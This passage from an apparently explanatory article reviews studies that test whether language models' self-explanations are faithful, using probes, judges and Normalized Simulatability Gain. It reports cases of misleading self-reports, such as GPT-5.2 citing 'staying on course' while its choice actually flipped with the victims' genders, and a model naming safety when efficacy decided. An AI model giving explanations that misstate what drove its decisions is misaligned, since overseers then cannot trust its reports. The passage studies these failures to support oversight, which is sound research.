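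The probes detected the justifications written to order in all seven models. But in the two models that had human labels for comparison, these probes failed to detect the reasoning that the experts had called unfaithful. The probes trained on unmentioned hints did somewhat better, with an average AUROC of 0.62 on wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on the same kind of maths problems didn't transfer at all.

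This is only indirect evidence about judges, because it comes from probes and the human labels are a doubtful reference. Still, the justifications written on request were the easiest kind of unfaithful reasoning to produce in quantity, and a detector's success on them was little evidence that it would work on other cases. Validating a judge only on planted hints could have the same problem.

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark could overstate or understate its accuracy on real decisions. Freedman and Toni's judges missed the driver much less often when one factor clearly stood out, and a real decision might have one overwhelming reason where a benchmark has four evenly matched factors. But real decisions also have more candidate factors, and GPT-5-mini's judge did worse with six factors than with four.

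When measuring what drove a decision is laborious but possible, an overseer can avoid much of the circularity by checking a random sample of real decisions. Suppose an organisation draws 100 of its agent's decisions at random, runs a full set of interventions on each, and finds that the judge named the most influential factor in 60. The judge's accuracy on that organisation's decisions is then probably between about 50% and 70%. This range is wide, but it applies to the decisions the organisation cares about. The sample has to be random because picking the cases that are easiest to test would produce another benchmark of easy cases.

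Sampling can't help with decisions that nobody can rerun, or with factors that nobody thought to change. If the agent closed the account because of the customer's name, but the researchers varied only the contents of the emails, they would attribute the decision to some other factor. They would then count a judge as correct for naming that factor and wrong for naming the real cause.

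## Is it better to have the judge predict the model's behaviour?

Researchers can avoid some of the trouble with reference labels by using a predicting judge, which reads an explanation and predicts the model's answer to a related question. They can check the prediction by asking the model that question, so they don't have to establish beforehand what drove the original choice.

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour. (The outcome question in the recourse study was a step in this direction, but it produced a rating rather than a prediction.) *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much explanations improve simulatability:

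1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a related question from the same dataset, about a patient who differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation added.
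5. The first model answers the related question, which settles whether each prediction was right.

The study's measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them, so the error rate fell from 28.82% to 18.56%. The NSG is the share of errors that the explanations removed, which here is 10.26 / 28.82, or 35.6%. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

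The division can change which model ranks higher. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations raised prediction accuracy by 7.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's raised it by 7.4. But Opus was easier to predict without explanations, which left fewer errors to remove, so its NSG is higher (28.4% against 26.8%). The confidence intervals overlap, so neither ranking means much.

### Results for 18 models

The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size, and the highest scorer, Gemma 3 4B, is a small model. More reasoning effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

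NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, a car could hit a barrier and kill four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course.

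In the study, a case counts as "highly misleading" when all five predictors are wrong after reading the explanation. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models listed. The term is a bit strong, because it includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

Explanations also can't prevent every prediction error, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated the best possible NSG by imagining a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

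### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation might help the predictor simply by explaining how blood pressure or chest pain relates to heart disease, which any competent model could do. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They also excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

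| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

A model's own explanation was more useful in every family, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time there, while Sonnet stressed her low pay in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the related question, she had been there longer and had a higher degree, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer but Sonnet didn't. All five predictors got each model's answer to that question right when given that model's explanation and wrong when given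 the other model's.

Still, the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the NSG isn't evidence of self-knowledge. That doesn't make the models' own explanations unfaithful, because if two models both rely on tenure, either one's explanation is true of both.

The remaining 2 to 4 points are harder to interpret. A reasoning model may explain itself better because it can reread its own reasoning, but that can't fully explain the advantage. The Gemma models don't produce such reasoning, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with reasoning turned off (95% CI 4.5 to 13.2). The explanation may also have shaped the answer. The researchers randomly varied which came first, and a model that writes "short tenure is the main risk" before answering doesn't need introspection to report what it relied on.

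The comparison is also a fairly easy test for the models, because the outsiders were explaining their own answers rather than the other model's and had no record of its past behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, an outsider with such a record predicted models slightly better than the models predicted themselves. So a model's explanation seems to contain something about that model that other models don't supply by default, but an outsider might be able to learn it by studying the model's behaviour.

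### The gain depends on the judge and the questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* kept the explanations the same and varied the follow-up questions. The original questions had yes-or-no answers and required some general knowledge. Language models wrote three sets of follow-ups. The researchers built four more by making specific changes, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", replacing a key word, adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

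Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The best questions for showing a gain also differed between the judges. Questions that added background facts worked much less well with the stronger judge, which already predicted 62.7% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. The weaker judge scored below chance on these yes-or-no questions, apparently because the judges could decline to guess. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often once they have an explanation.

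When 28 people did the same task for GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more right answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant first predicted the model's answer correctly without an explanation. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the participant reasonably but wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

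The LLM judge and the people gave the same prediction only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, which is poor agreement for yes-or-no questions. So even if an explanation greatly improves an LLM judge's predictions, that is weak evidence that it would help a human overseer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, compared different kinds of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a short justification after it. Others were *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer when altered. A fixed template turned these into sentences, such as "The most important token for the model's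 prediction is 'Arthur'".

For the Llama model, two judges made the predictions. The gains are in percentage points and measure how much more often the predictions exactly matched the model's answers. The last column shows how often the two judges made the same prediction after reading the explanation.

| Explanation | Gain with GPT-5-mini | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
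| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 | 52.7% |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 28.6% |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 35.9% |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35.2% |
| Influential sentence and word, reworded by an LLM | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14.2% |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 31.9% |

Both judges did best with the chain of thought, and Hong and Roth conclude that the overall pattern is similar. The other rows support this conclusion less well. Quoting the most influential sentence looks very useful with GPT-5-mini as the judge but only slightly useful with DeepSeek-R1. Exact agreement is a strict test for free-text answers, but the judges often disagreed even about whether the model would answer. With the reworded explanations, they agreed on this in only 16.9% of cases, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "no answer" much more often.

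Predictors agree fairly well about which models are easiest to predict from their explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five predictors' rankings of 18 models had a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Rankings based on the average of four predictors agreed more closely, at 0.95, but any two groups of four share three predictors, so much of that agreement is automatic. Using several predictors therefore seems sensible for comparing models, but a single predictor's result on a single explanation is much less dependable.

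The best format also varied between studies. Chain of thought was far ahead in this comparison, but slightly behind later justifications in the yes-or-no study. With the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user beat the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. The formats differ in length and content from study to study, so chain of thought can't be given a single rank across them.

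### Does better prediction mean a more faithful explanation?

An explanation can improve predictions by revealing information that has nothing to do with how the model decides. The judge prompts that Hong and Roth printed contain the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, although their description of the method includes it. If the judge didn't see the passage, any explanation that quotes it would help. In one example, the judge had to predict the model's answer about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. The model's chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and this was enough for the judge to predict correctly that the model would give no answer.

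Llama's chains of thought also helped predict the other two models' answers, with an average gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Hong and Roth acknowledge that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. They argue that leaked answers can't explain all of the benefit, because chains of thought were also the only explanations that consistently helped when they trained small models, which did see the passage, to imitate the larger ones.

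This leak can't occur in the study of 18 models, where the predictor sees every feature of both cases. But that study takes its related questions from existing data to keep them realistic, and in realistic data some features tend to change together. Suppose a model decides by salary but explains its answer by job level. If most employees with senior jobs also have high salaries, a predictor that relies on job level will usually be right, and the explanation will score well despite giving the wrong reason. Artificial cases can separate the two features, but some will be odd, such as executives on entry-level pay. A researcher who wants to know which of two correlated features drove a decision probably has to accept such cases.

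Another problem is that a strong judge may predict the model well without any explanation. NSG accounts for this by dividing the gain in accuracy by the judge's error rate without the explanation, but the result is unstable when that rate is low. In a test of 100 predictions, a single additional correct answer can raise accuracy from 95% to 96% and give an NSG of 20%. Keeping only the questions that the judge got wrong without the explanation would bias the result, because even a useless explanation can't make a wrong prediction worse. A separate judge could select the hard questions instead. If a judge already predicts the model nearly perfectly, a small gain isn't evidence that the explanation is false.

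Weak judges can make a faithful explanation look useless. Hong and Roth's attributions come from measured effects on the model's answers, so they are more likely to be faithful than a justification written afterwards. Yet when an LLM put the same sentence and word into more fluent prose, GPT-5-mini's gain fell from 8.9 points to 1.7, even though the evidence behind the explanation was unchanged. Repeating the test with a stronger judge helps to show whether the problem lies in the explanation or the judge.

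Some honest explanations can't help any judge predict the model's behaviour. In another dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the outcomes were equivalent. That explanation may be faithful, but to check it, the researchers would have to ask the model repeatedly and see whether its choices vary.

Finally, the related questions may never test the factor that mattered. In the first drug example, where the model named safety but efficacy decided the choice, neutralising safety would expose the false self-report. Questions about adherence, such as setting it to medium, wouldn't, because drug B wins whichever reason is true. GPT-5.2's explanation about staying on course would also have seemed fine if nobody had swapped the genders.

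For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the related questions moved further from the original, probably because an explanation of one case is less informative about less similar cases. So it is better to choose nearby questions on which the stated reason and the likely alternatives lead to different answers. The researcher has to guess those alternatives, so this test, like occlusion, will miss an influence that nobody suspects.

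### Compared with direct scoring

A judge that scores factors or rates explanations needs one query per decision, while a judge that predicts behaviour needs two for every related question, and the model must also answer that question. With 7,000 pairs and five predictors, the design used for the 18 models requires 70,000 predictions per model.

The extra queries make the judge's mistakes visible. When a plausible explanation misleads a judge that predicts the model's behaviour, the prediction turns out wrong, whereas a misled rating judge gives a high rating that looks like any other. This is the main reason to prefer prediction when testing whether a model's explanations are generally informative.

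Prediction is much less useful for judging one explanation. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on ten related questions, and the judge gets seven right without the explanation and eight with it. The NSG is 33%, close to the best models' averages, but that gain comes from one answer. An average gain can also hide explanations that mislead the judge. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's after-the-fact justifications, 90 of its predictions went from wrong to right and 51 went from right to wrong, for a net gain of only 3.2 points. An overseer who relied on one of those justifications could not tell which group it belonged to.

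A failed prediction also doesn't identify what drove the decision, whereas a judge that scores factors at least names a candidate. Researchers can recover some of this information by checking which changed features are associated with failed predictions. On the breast cancer questions, all five predictors were 1.83 times as likely to be wrong when the related case differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. On the income questions, changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference. Such patterns show where a model's explanations are least reliable, but finding them requires many cases.

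Like occlusion, this test only works if researchers can rerun the model. If they can, and the self-report is a single factor from a list, they don't need the judge. A self-report of "safety" already implies a prediction about what happens when safety is neutralised, so researchers can test that directly. A predicting judge is worth using mainly when the explanation is free text that weighs several factors, because someone then has to work out what it implies for a new case.
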